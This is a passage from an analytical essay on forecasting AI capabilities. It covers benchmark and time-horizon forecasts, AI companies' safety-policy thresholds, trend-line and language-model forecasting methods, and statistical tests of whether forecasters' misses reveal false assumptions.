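Even a correct forecast of the time horizon would not have predicted how useful the models are in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. These ratios don't show that METR's staff misjudged their own test, because the internal tasks are messier and harder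 to score. METR has started to include such work. It asked models to design evaluations its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough.

### Thresholds, goals and predictions

AI companies' safety policies contain many statements about future abilities, but most are not predictions of test results. A threshold commits a company to act if a model reaches some level of ability, and it doesn't need a date or probability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automating research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The policy does not give the probability that the next model will cross it.

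The second way to cross this threshold does involve a forecast. It requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, meaning two years of normal progress in one, with the automation of research as a plausible main cause. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they produce a ninefold gain, and the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain. Anthropic could therefore decide that it had crossed the threshold based on its own expectations. A recorded probability would let people check later whether those expectations were sound.

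Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff would have difficulty attaching predictions to all the thresholds. They could still record predictions for each test once they had designed it.

Anthropic also publishes goals for its safety work and promises to grade its progress publicly. The grades will record what the company achieved, but a company can meet all its safety goals and still badly misjudge its next model's capabilities. The goals are also a poor guide to what Anthropic expects to achieve, since it describes them as ambitious.

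Executives' and employees' forecasts about the distant future are harder to check than predictions of test results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027. The forecast has a date but no specified test, so people could disagree about whether it had come true. Survey answers from a company's staff about when AI will transform science have the same weakness and may take decades to check.

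OpenAI's HumanEval predictions are closer to what a scored record needs because they concerned a fixed test and a particular model, but they covered only that model. Outsiders would need a scored series of predictions for successive models to judge whether a company usually underestimates its own systems, and neither OpenAI's report nor Anthropic's policy comes with one.

### Secrecy, incentives and inside knowledge

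Companies have a commercial reason to keep their predictions private. A forecast for an unreleased model could reveal to competitors how large it is, when it will be ready and which methods work. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size, training method and computing power. Its graphs of the successful predictions show computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

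Outside evaluators face similar limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence but removed most of what METR found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. It allowed METR to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic's concern is reasonable if the evidence reveals research methods, but readers then have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible readings.

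Secrecy is a weaker excuse for not recording a forecast than for not publishing one. A company could give an evaluator a dated forecast to publish after the model's release. By then, the predicted score would reveal little beyond the actual score.

A more serious problem is that a developer can influence the result it has predicted. DeepMind's extra 30% came from a few weeks of effort on existing models. A company could keep working until it reached its predicted score, then stop. It might also prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because a high one could require it to add costly safeguards. On a product benchmark, it might forecast a modest score to make a good one look like a breakthrough. Fixing the testing effort in advance, or having an outside evaluator run the test, would reduce these problems.

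A developer's accurate prediction does not show what the public should have expected, because developers, like other insiders, have information the public lacks. But a developer's wrong prediction is more worrying than an outsider's, because it is less likely to result from poor access to information.

### Do forecasts change decisions?

A former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argues in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that forecasting has had little practical value. Donors connected with effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on it, by the author's estimate, mostly on platforms, tools and research. The author credits other donations with getting hens out of cages and saving lives from malaria, but knows of hardly any case where a forecast demonstrably improved a decision. Forecasting may also feel more useful than it is, because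 it is an enjoyable game that lets people be right when others are wrong.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed some very important decisions, but that many details were confidential. He compared it to other research for public use, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. He was also very uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future. The institute had shown confidential case studies to its funders, who could judge them better than the public can. But the funders had already chosen to fund the work, and the original author pointed out that people employed in forecasting have a reason to overrate it.

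A forecaster from the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, partly agreed with the criticism. He thought too much money had gone to platforms and research and too little to direct work with decision-makers. He wrote that the centre had advised leading AI companies and a British minister's team, but he could not give specifics either. Another participant thought that a British government evaluation of Mythos had been critical to Anthropic's decision not to release the model publicly at first. If so, a test result changed the decision, possibly without any forecast.

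Eva Vivalt, one of the economists behind the Social Science Prediction Platform, was confident that organisations with enormous budgets were interested in forecasts, but she expected the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. That expectation is the most credible testimony in the exchange because she runs a forecasting platform and it goes against her interest.

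The objection is strong against unsolicited public forecasts but weaker against a developer's predictions about its own models, which can have practical uses. A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat many times with different settings, so OpenAI tested its methods on small models, extrapolated from the results, and compared the final run with the prediction. A loss far from the predicted one could have alerted engineers to a fault. DeepMind wants its tests to give a warning some time before a model becomes dangerous, and estimating when that will happen could help it decide how soon to prepare safeguards.

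Neither company has shown that a recorded prediction changed what it did. Good evidence would be a decision rule written before the forecast. For example, a company could commit to finishing a certain safeguard before training its next model if its staff give that model more than a 20% chance of passing a certain test. Outsiders could then check whether the company followed the rule, even if it kept the forecast secret until the model's release.

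## Would a trend line or an AI model have predicted better?

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting a curve to the results of smaller models and extending it. Forecasters in contests and surveys relied more on judgement. An analyst can check whether their judgement helped by applying a simple rule to the same questions, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue. If the rule's error is about as large as the forecasters', their error is only weak evidence that they judged badly.

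Anyone who predicted in 2021 that MATH scores would not change would have missed the 2022 result by 43.4 percentage points. The Hypermind forecasters missed by 37.6 points, an error about one-eighth smaller. A trend line would probably not have done much better, because the benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. The evidence available in 2021 pointed to a low score, whether a person or an AI model interpreted it.

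An analyst can check LEAP's forecasts of time horizons in the same way. The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which matches the growth rate METR originally found for time horizons since 2019. A model came close to 3.4 hours within weeks, so the old trend seemed to have underestimated progress as much as the experts had. But the experts' date for an eight-hour horizon was later than that trend implies, so if their date turns out to be too late, the trend's date will not be too late by as much.

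The analyst has to choose the trend before seeing the result. By spring 2026 the AI Futures Project had adopted a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which gives a time horizon of 5.5 to 6.4 hours for the end of the year. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that time horizons grow exponentially at all. With this much choice, someone who picks the trend afterwards can make the same forecaster look cautious or reckless.

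### Why "no change" did well in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the superforecasters and domain experts in the tournament with two algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the one that extended the trend.

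This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Suppose an organiser asks about 20 independent disasters, each with a true probability of 2%. There is a 67% chance that none of them happens, in which case a rule that always answers 0% gets a perfect Brier score and a forecaster who correctly answers 2% each time gets a slightly worse one. Over many such sets, the forecaster would do slightly better, with an average penalty of 0.0196 against the rule's 0.02. The logarithmic score would give the rule an infinite penalty the first time a disaster happened, but a tournament may end before then.

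Other questions were about quantities that change slowly. If a quantity has grown by about 3% a year for a decade, extending the trend leaves little error, and a forecaster who adjusts the figure in response to the news can easily add more error than they remove. Expecting a breakthrough can also lead to large errors. On the question about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, a prediction of zero for 2024 would have missed by 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median missed by 0.31 million and the experts' by 0.59 million.

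Only a few of the 38 resolved questions were about AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly and a forecast of "no change" would have done badly. The algorithms' overall success therefore does not show that they would have won on those questions.

The median did better than individuals because people's independent errors partly cancel out, but shared errors remain. If each forecast has a shared error of typically 10 points and an independent error of typically 20, one person's forecast is typically off by about √(10² + 20²), or 22 points. Averaging 25 people's forecasts reduces this to √(10² + 20²/25), or about 11 points, and adding more forecasters cannot reduce it below 10. A large crowd can therefore be less accurate than a trend line if its members share a false assumption.

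### From release date to benchmark score

In February 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published a more elaborate trend forecast, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. It predicts the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) explain the method in a paper of the same title.

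The method starts from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Pimpale and colleagues selected the models that had a higher rating than any earlier model and fitted a straight line to them:

z = a + bx

Here x is the release date and z is the rating. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score y:

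y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + dz)))

The constants a, b, c and d come from past data. Putting January 2026 into the first equation gives a rating, and putting that rating into the second gives the predicted best score for that date.

The S-shaped curve keeps the prediction between 0 and 100%. It becomes a straight line when the score is converted to log-odds, so the method assumes that the log-odds of success grow by the same amount every year. Suppose the best rating rises by 120 points a year and each point adds 0.012 to the log-odds, so the log-odds rise by 1.44 a year. A score of 60% would become 86% after one year and 96% after two, so the yearly gain would shrink from 26 percentage points to 10 even though the rating keeps rising at the same rate.

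Pimpale and colleagues could have fitted scores directly to dates. By going through the ratings, they could use every model to estimate the second equation, instead of only the few that held a record. To see whether this helped, they tested six versions of the method on 38 existing models and six older benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each version to the earliest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square error) for record-holding models, in percentage points:

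| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through a summary of other benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Computing power used in training | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The summary of other benchmark scores worked best, but not all the leading models had those scores, so Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings, which nearly all of them had. Each group contained few record-holding models, so the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 may be due to chance. These tests also can't replace a recorded prediction, because the researchers chose which of the six versions to use after seeing how all of them had done.

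Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best performance from a model. With only a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for basic agents and 87% for the best ones.

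### The trend against the survey

The AI Digest survey closed a month before Apollo Research published its forecasts, so respondents had nearly the same evidence. The results below are the ones Epoch AI reported for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | AI Digest median | Apollo Research's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 (basic agents only) | 1.13 |

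On SWE-bench Verified, the trend line's prediction was 6.1 points too high and the respondents' was 7.1. (One passage of the paper gives the trend's prediction as 85% instead of 87%, which would reduce its error to about four points.) On Cybench both were too low, the trend by 16 points and the respondents by 20. The trend line was slightly more accurate on both benchmarks, but it erred in the same direction as the respondents. This makes it less likely that their errors came from enthusiasm about software engineering or a blind spot about hacking.

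The benchmarks are a better explanation. Pimpale and colleagues set the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified at 100%, although perhaps 5% to 10% of its problems are flawed. A lower maximum would probably have lowered their forecast. Their high and low forecasts for Cybench were only 11 points apart, which Apollo Research attributes to the limited effort put into optimising agents for the benchmark so far. Past scores therefore probably understated what the models could do.

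RE-Bench is a less fair comparison, because Apollo Research had no scores from well-optimised agents and made only a low forecast. It expected basic agents to reach a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that few results could have contradicted it. Apollo Research calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the past data and refitting the curves, so it covers uncertainty about the fitted trend but not the chance that the trend will change.

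Apollo Research listed four limitations:

- The agents it tested had little optimisation, and later ones could do better.
- There are few leading models to fit a trend to.
- The three benchmarks cover only software, cybersecurity and machine learning.
- Almost all the data came from models that improved mainly through larger training runs, before companies began to make models reason at length before answering.

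Some of the researchers therefore thought the forecasts were too low. They were right about Cybench, but their best-known forecast, for SWE-bench Verified, was too high.

### When the trend changes

The arrival of reasoning models did change some trends. Epoch AI reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and by 6 for others. The best reasoning model scored 136.6 in September 2024 and 147.1 in April 2025. At the slower rate, that rise would have taken about 21 months instead of seven. But a forecaster would have been wrong to expect every measure to speed up. Three of the four that Epoch AI examined did. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

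A sharper break appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. Loss comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

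*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text grew by about 2% a year before February and 17% a year afterward. Someone who extended the old line from February to November 2026 would have predicted a fall of 0.017, while the new line gives a fall of 0.117.

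Nobody outside OpenAI could have made that forecast, because the figures were private. The break is also easier to see in hindsight. A line that can bend wherever the fit is best always fits at least as well as a straight one, and only some of the 13 models came out after the bend. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI concedes it used little test data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can change the average loss per piece even if a model predicts the text equally well. This could distort the early part of the graph, but it would not explain a bend in 2026.

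Even if the bend is real, it is unclear which line to extend into 2027. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed gains all at once. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had described the model released around the time of the bend as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the old line was unusually flat and the new one is unusually steep. A line from the first model to the last would fall by roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one.

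A correct forecast of the loss would still have predicted benchmark scores poorly. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over that period, OpenAI's models improved greatly at mathematics and programming, mostly through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

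The opposite happened in 2026, when loss left its old trend while two indices of general capability stayed on theirs, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use long outputs. A forecaster who inferred from the loss that the indices would bend just as sharply would have been wrong.

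### Asking a language model for the score

A language model can use evidence that a trend line leaves out, such as a description of the test. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, examined whether a description is enough to predict a score. They collected 2,290 results from 1,519 papers and wrote a description of the task, the data and the test conditions for each result. The forecasting model reads the description and predicts the score on a scale from 0 to 100, without seeing any test questions or earlier results.

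For comparison, six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning, each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions.

| Forecaster | Average error on the 140 results | Correlation with the actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average score every time | 21.7 points | none |
| Human experts | 19.6 points | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 13.6 points | 0.69 |

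The experts did only slightly better than a constant guess, but Park and colleagues calculated that constant from the actual results, which gave it an unfair advantage. Simple algorithms also did little better than a constant on the full collection. One that predicted a score from the most similar descriptions had an average error of 21.2 points on the papers from 2025, compared with 23.0 for the constant and 14.6 for GPT-5. GPT-5's confidence was a partial guide to its accuracy, with an average error of 9.9 points on its most confident predictions.

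These figures would mean little if GPT-5 had access to the results, so Park and colleagues took several precautions. They removed dataset names and all results from the descriptions, then found no names or performance figures in a sample of 30. They used papers from 2025 as the main test because the models' training data generally ended in 2024. GPT-5's error was almost the same on older papers (14.7 points), which suggests that it was not relying on memorized results. GPT-5's built-in web search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so they replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers.

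Park and colleagues also ran a live test in September 2025, in which GPT-5 predicted 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. They discarded any prediction for which the web search had found the paper itself. The average error was 14.0 points with web search and 15.0 without. GPT-5 also predicted that the error in this study would be 16.0 points, and it was 14.7.

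Some leakage may remain in the main collection, because later papers often copy results from earlier ones. But GPT-5 was nearly as accurate on new datasets as on established ones, and the live test largely avoids the problem.

The comparison with people has other weaknesses. Each expert worked alone, and a median of several experts' answers would probably have been more accurate. More importantly, most of the results concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which already existed, so GPT-5 was predicting how a familiar model would do on a new test. The MATH and AI Digest forecasters already knew the test and had to predict how future models would do on it. A forecaster who is good at the first task may not be good at the second.

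The method could still help evaluators who forgot to record a prediction. They could later ask for a forecast from a model whose training ended before the result appeared. Hindsight bias would not affect its forecast, provided the model had no access to the result. The forecast would be a useful mechanical comparison, but it would not show what researchers had expected at the time.

### Bots against professional forecasters

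In live tournaments on general questions, AI systems have almost caught up with the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

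The size of the bot team affected how well it did. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Combining forecasts does not help much if most of them are poor, or if the bots make the same errors because they use similar models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark of forecasting ability. Neither result shows that bots can predict AI benchmark scores as well as people can. Metaculus lists "AI itself" among the subjects of its bot tournaments, along with science, health and geopolitics. The summer comparison averages over all of them, so a bot could match the professionals overall and still underestimate the next AI model.

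## When does a miss reveal a false assumption?

Even a well-calibrated forecaster misses sometimes. If four results are independent and each has a calibrated 90% interval, two or more will fall outside about 5% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05

This happened in the first year of Steinhardt's contest, when the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside their intervals. But the two results were not independent, because both benchmarks test similar language models. If the two forecasts always missed together, the chance of both missing would be about 11%.

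Counting misses also leaves out their size. If forecasters gave only a 0.1% chance to a score as high as the one on MATH, that miss alone is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the count of two misses. But an analyst who picks the worst miss has to allow for the number of questions. If a calibrated forecaster predicts 38 independent results, there is a 32% chance that at least one falls in a range the forecaster gave a 1% chance.

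An analyst can test for bias in one direction by counting how many results exceed the median forecast. Even if the medians are unbiased, at least four of five independent results will exceed them 19% of the time. In the AI Digest survey, four of the five benchmark results exceeded the median, two of them by very little, so the count is not evidence that respondents were too cautious.

A longer record is more informative. If a forecaster's medians are unbiased, 15 or more of 20 results will exceed them only 2% of the time. But even 20 questions can fail to reveal a real bias. If the medians are too low 70% of the time, 15 or more results will exceed them in only 42% of sets of 20.

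### One cause behind several misses

These figures change a great deal if the errors have a common cause. The last column below assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

| Results above unbiased medians | Chance if errors are independent | Chance if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 5 | 19% | 33% |
| All 5 | 3% | 17% |
| At least 15 of 20 | 2% | 29% |

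For an average error, n results with a correlation of ρ are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five results with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2.

Reasoning models, which more than doubled the growth of Epoch AI's capability index, could produce a correlation this strong. Someone who predicted scores on five benchmarks in the summer of 2024 by extending the older trend could easily have guessed too low on all five for this one reason.

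Even then, the forecaster may not have made a false assumption. If they had written down a 20% chance of a new training method within a year, the five misses would amount to one unlikely event that they had allowed for. But if they had never considered the possibility, the misses would reveal an oversight. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

Successive misses are better evidence of a false assumption than simultaneous ones. A forecaster who learns of an underestimate should correct for it, so the next result should be about equally likely to fall on either side of the new median. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this reasoning. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 did much better than its author had expected, but this alone was only a small reason to change the forecast, because some models will improve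 greatly on their predecessors. The author changed it more after Opus 4.6 also did better than expected.

Hypermind's forecasters made two such misses on MMLU. Their forecasts were far too low in 2022 and again in 2023, when they could already see the 2022 result. If their 90% intervals were calibrated and their errors independent, two results in a row would land above the interval only one time in 400. However, a participant in the discussion of *AI forecasting two years in* asked whether the second set included old forecasts that people had never updated. If it did, part of the second miss is the first one counted again.

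### Other innocent explanations

A forecast of the best published score can miss because of what companies test and report. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on Cybench, 20 points above the median forecast, but Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks, as Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence. The model solved 32 of those, and would have scored 80% if it had failed the missing task. The omission therefore explains at most two of the 20 points.

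The test may also have changed, as Epoch AI's FrontierMath did in June 2026 and OSWorld in July 2025. An analyst can measure the effect of such changes only by running the same model on both versions.

The effect of a deadline is easier to check. Setting the 2022 deadline one day earlier would have removed the large miss on MATH, but not the one on MMLU. According to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, the model Chinchilla set the MMLU record on 29 March, three months before the deadline.

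The forecasters may also be unrepresentative. Epoch AI thinks AI Digest's respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else. Their accurate median benchmark forecasts therefore do not show that the wider field expected the results. Their underestimate of revenue is more informative, because most other people would presumably have underestimated it by more.

People can also find an accurate forecaster by searching once the result is known. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. But among thousands of public predictions, a few will be right by luck.

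### What Steinhardt's written reasons showed

In July 2022, Steinhardt's research group spent an hour listing what might affect the next year's scores. He then published his forecasts and his reasons. For MATH, he estimated how many percentage points various improvements could add to Minerva's score of 50.3%. A year later, a version of GPT-4 held the new record of 69.6%, and he estimated what had produced that score.

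| Source of improvement | Possible gain, estimated in 2022 | Contribution, estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than majority vote for choosing among a model's answers | 8, at most 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
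| More general training data | not considered | 2 |

He had foreseen most of the sources, but he forgot that companies usually train larger models on more data. He also forgot that a new model can be worse in some respects. The record-setting model, for example, had extra training on only 1.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. For step-by-step reasoning, he had been thinking mainly of better ways to prompt a finished model, but the gain probably came from the researchers' training of their model on correct worked solutions that it had generated.

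The researchers also found a better method than majority vote, which added about ten points. Their result with the better method did not count because they had used training data that the forecasting question excluded. Steinhardt was therefore right that someone could improve on majority vote, although the official score does not reflect this.

His estimates for 2023 are partly guesswork, because OpenAI published few details of GPT-4. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, he predicted a median gain of 21 points, with a 25th percentile of 14, assuming that a large organisation tried to improve the score. The actual gain was 19 points, slightly below his median, so on this measure he had not underestimated innovation. In the review, he asked whether he had, but he summarised his forecast incompletely, recalling only that he had said a gain of 14 points was easy to imagine.

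The record also lets readers check Steinhardt's assumption that progress would slow. He had noticed that this often happens after a large early jump on a benchmark. MATH scores had been rising by 2.9 points a month, and he thought 60% of that pace was plausible, which would give a score of 71%. The actual pace was 55% of the earlier one. On MMLU, he expected a smaller slowdown, to 75% of the previous 1.2 points a month, because more people had already worked on it. The pace rose to 1.6 points a month. The assumption therefore held only on MATH, although both results were well inside his distributions.

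### When the stated reasons do not explain the miss

A forecaster's stated reason can be false but have had little effect on the forecast. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen AI Digest respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts, and found two likely causes of the underestimated scores. Some respondents emphasised how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores. Many also expected companies to hold back high scores.

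Ignoring the trend explains little of the miss, because Apollo Research extended it and still forecast 66%, only four points above the respondents' median. The belief about companies was wrong in Anthropic's case, but the respondents who explained their answers may not have been typical. An analyst could estimate the effect of this belief by comparing the forecasts of respondents who did and did not mention it.

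Respondents who were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified gave better reasons. They argued that reasoning models are well suited to programming, that companies work hard to do well on this benchmark, and that scores tend to increase quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI considers all these arguments broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the score was not closer to 90%. It suggests that the shortfall might be random.

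The baseline may explain more. From the displayed record of 71.7%, the median forecast of 88% implied a gain of 16 points. From 62%, the best score under the question's rules, the actual gain was 19. Respondents who relied on the displayed record may therefore have slightly underestimated progress and still overestimated the final score. (Those who answered before the organisers updated the record saw 55%, so this explanation does not cover everyone.)

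Related questions can help to rule out an explanation for a miss. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. If they had mainly expected OpenAI to hide alarming abilities, they should also have given low probabilities to increases in its cybersecurity and autonomy ratings, but they gave 60% and 65%. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biology. Many respondents wrote that they doubted AI could help much, but OpenAI's decision to raise the rating is weak evidence that they were wrong, because the company could do so without measuring novices' success. In the laboratory trial that summer, novices with AI were no more successful on the main measure than those without it.

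Forecasters who did not write down their reasons may later settle on the wrong explanation for a miss. Cotra had predicted revenue of about $17 billion, far below the actual annualised rate. She first thought she had misread the question as asking about the whole year's revenue, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. She explains on Planned Obsolescence that she then realised she must have multiplied the displayed baseline by an expected growth rate. If so, misreading the question did not cause the error. Had she recorded her reasoning in a sentence at the time, she would have known which explanation was right.

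Forecasters who think they have found a false assumption can correct it and see whether their next forecasts improve. Todd identified two causes of his low forecasts in early 2025. He had often chosen a figure halfway between the old trend and a faster one that began in 2024, because he did not know which would continue. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although in log-odds it is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He writes that he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. This is some evidence that he identified the causes correctly, but he made few forecasts and graded them himself.

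### Six assumptions tested against the record

Many of the largest underestimates, including those for MATH in 2022, the Olympiad and the virology test, are what we would expect if forecasters assumed that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Original mathematics is an even clearer case. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, came in November 2026, about 28 years earlier.

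Dan Mayland considered this source of error when he forecast the Millennium Prize Problems. In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he described a pre-mortem, in which forecasters imagine they were wrong and ask why. One possible reason was that he had forgotten Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can be good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy.

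Human difficulty is still a somewhat useful guide. At the 2025 Olympiad, both companies' systems solved the five easier problems and failed the hardest. Forecasters also underestimated scores on OSWorld, whose computer tasks are simple for people. Some respondents expected AI to struggle with images on a screen, but a model can do much of the work without using the images. Human difficulty may predict which problems on a test AI will solve first better than it predicts when AI will do well on the whole test.

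An assumption of smooth progress would explain why people missed Minerva's jump on MATH and o3's on FrontierMath. It is also consistent with Lifland and colleagues calling the acceleration in late 2026 "very unexpected". But people who expected rapid progress made mistakes too. Respondents who had just seen o3 predicted too high a FrontierMath score, and the *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The AI Futures Project first put actual progress at 65% of the predicted pace, then raised its preliminary estimate to 75% in July 2026. Forecasters should leave room for a jump, especially on a new benchmark, but not assume that one jump will soon lead to another.

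Several errors came from assuming that the displayed baseline was current and comparable. It was too low for Cybench and revenue, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. An analyst can easily test this assumption by substituting the correct figure and recalculating, which removes about half of the Cybench error and less than half of the revenue error. Forecasts can still be poor when the baseline is accurate. In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists saw the correct record for time horizons, but a new model nearly reached their year-end forecasts before the survey closed.

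The evidence is weaker that forecasters went wrong by expecting companies to hide alarming scores. This explanation fits the Cybench miss, and perhaps slightly the one on biological risk, but respondents correctly thought OpenAI would probably raise two other risk ratings. Companies do withhold some information, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research. Forecasters can reasonably expect some secrecy, but they should not assume that companies will hide a high benchmark score.

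Forecasters who assume that high test scores carry over to practical use would overestimate how much AI helps people. This happened in METR's trial with programmers and in the laboratory trial. Other forecasts of practical use were too low. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the figure at 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

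However, revenue doesn't prove that a tool is useful, because people can pay for one they wrongly believe helps them. METR's programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Mathematics is stronger evidence that abilities measured by tests can carry over to real work. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than a year before that date. Forecasters have therefore expected both too much and too little from test results. People in the two trials had to use the AI's help well, whereas a proof can be complete without a person adding anything.

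Finally, forecasters may assume that their intervals are wide enough. Hypermind's two misses on MMLU and the AI Digest revenue forecasts suggest that those intervals were too narrow. But across all seven AI Digest questions with 80% intervals, an average of 77% of the intervals contained the result. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because, although more than 100 people gave an interval for each question, there were only seven results to test the intervals against.

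### Why experts and superforecasters changed places

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI outcomes, and were therefore more accurate on them. Superforecasters came closer to the result of the laboratory trial. One simple explanation for both results is that the experts' forecasts were higher each time, which helped when AI did better than expected on benchmarks and hurt when novices did worse than expected in the laboratory. This explanation also fits the experts' larger errors on climate technology.

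LEAP provides some support for this explanation. In its late 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters usually made similar forecasts, but when the groups disagreed, experts tended to predict more progress. There are exceptions, such as the institute's question about the eight-hour time horizon, where superforecasters gave the earlier date.

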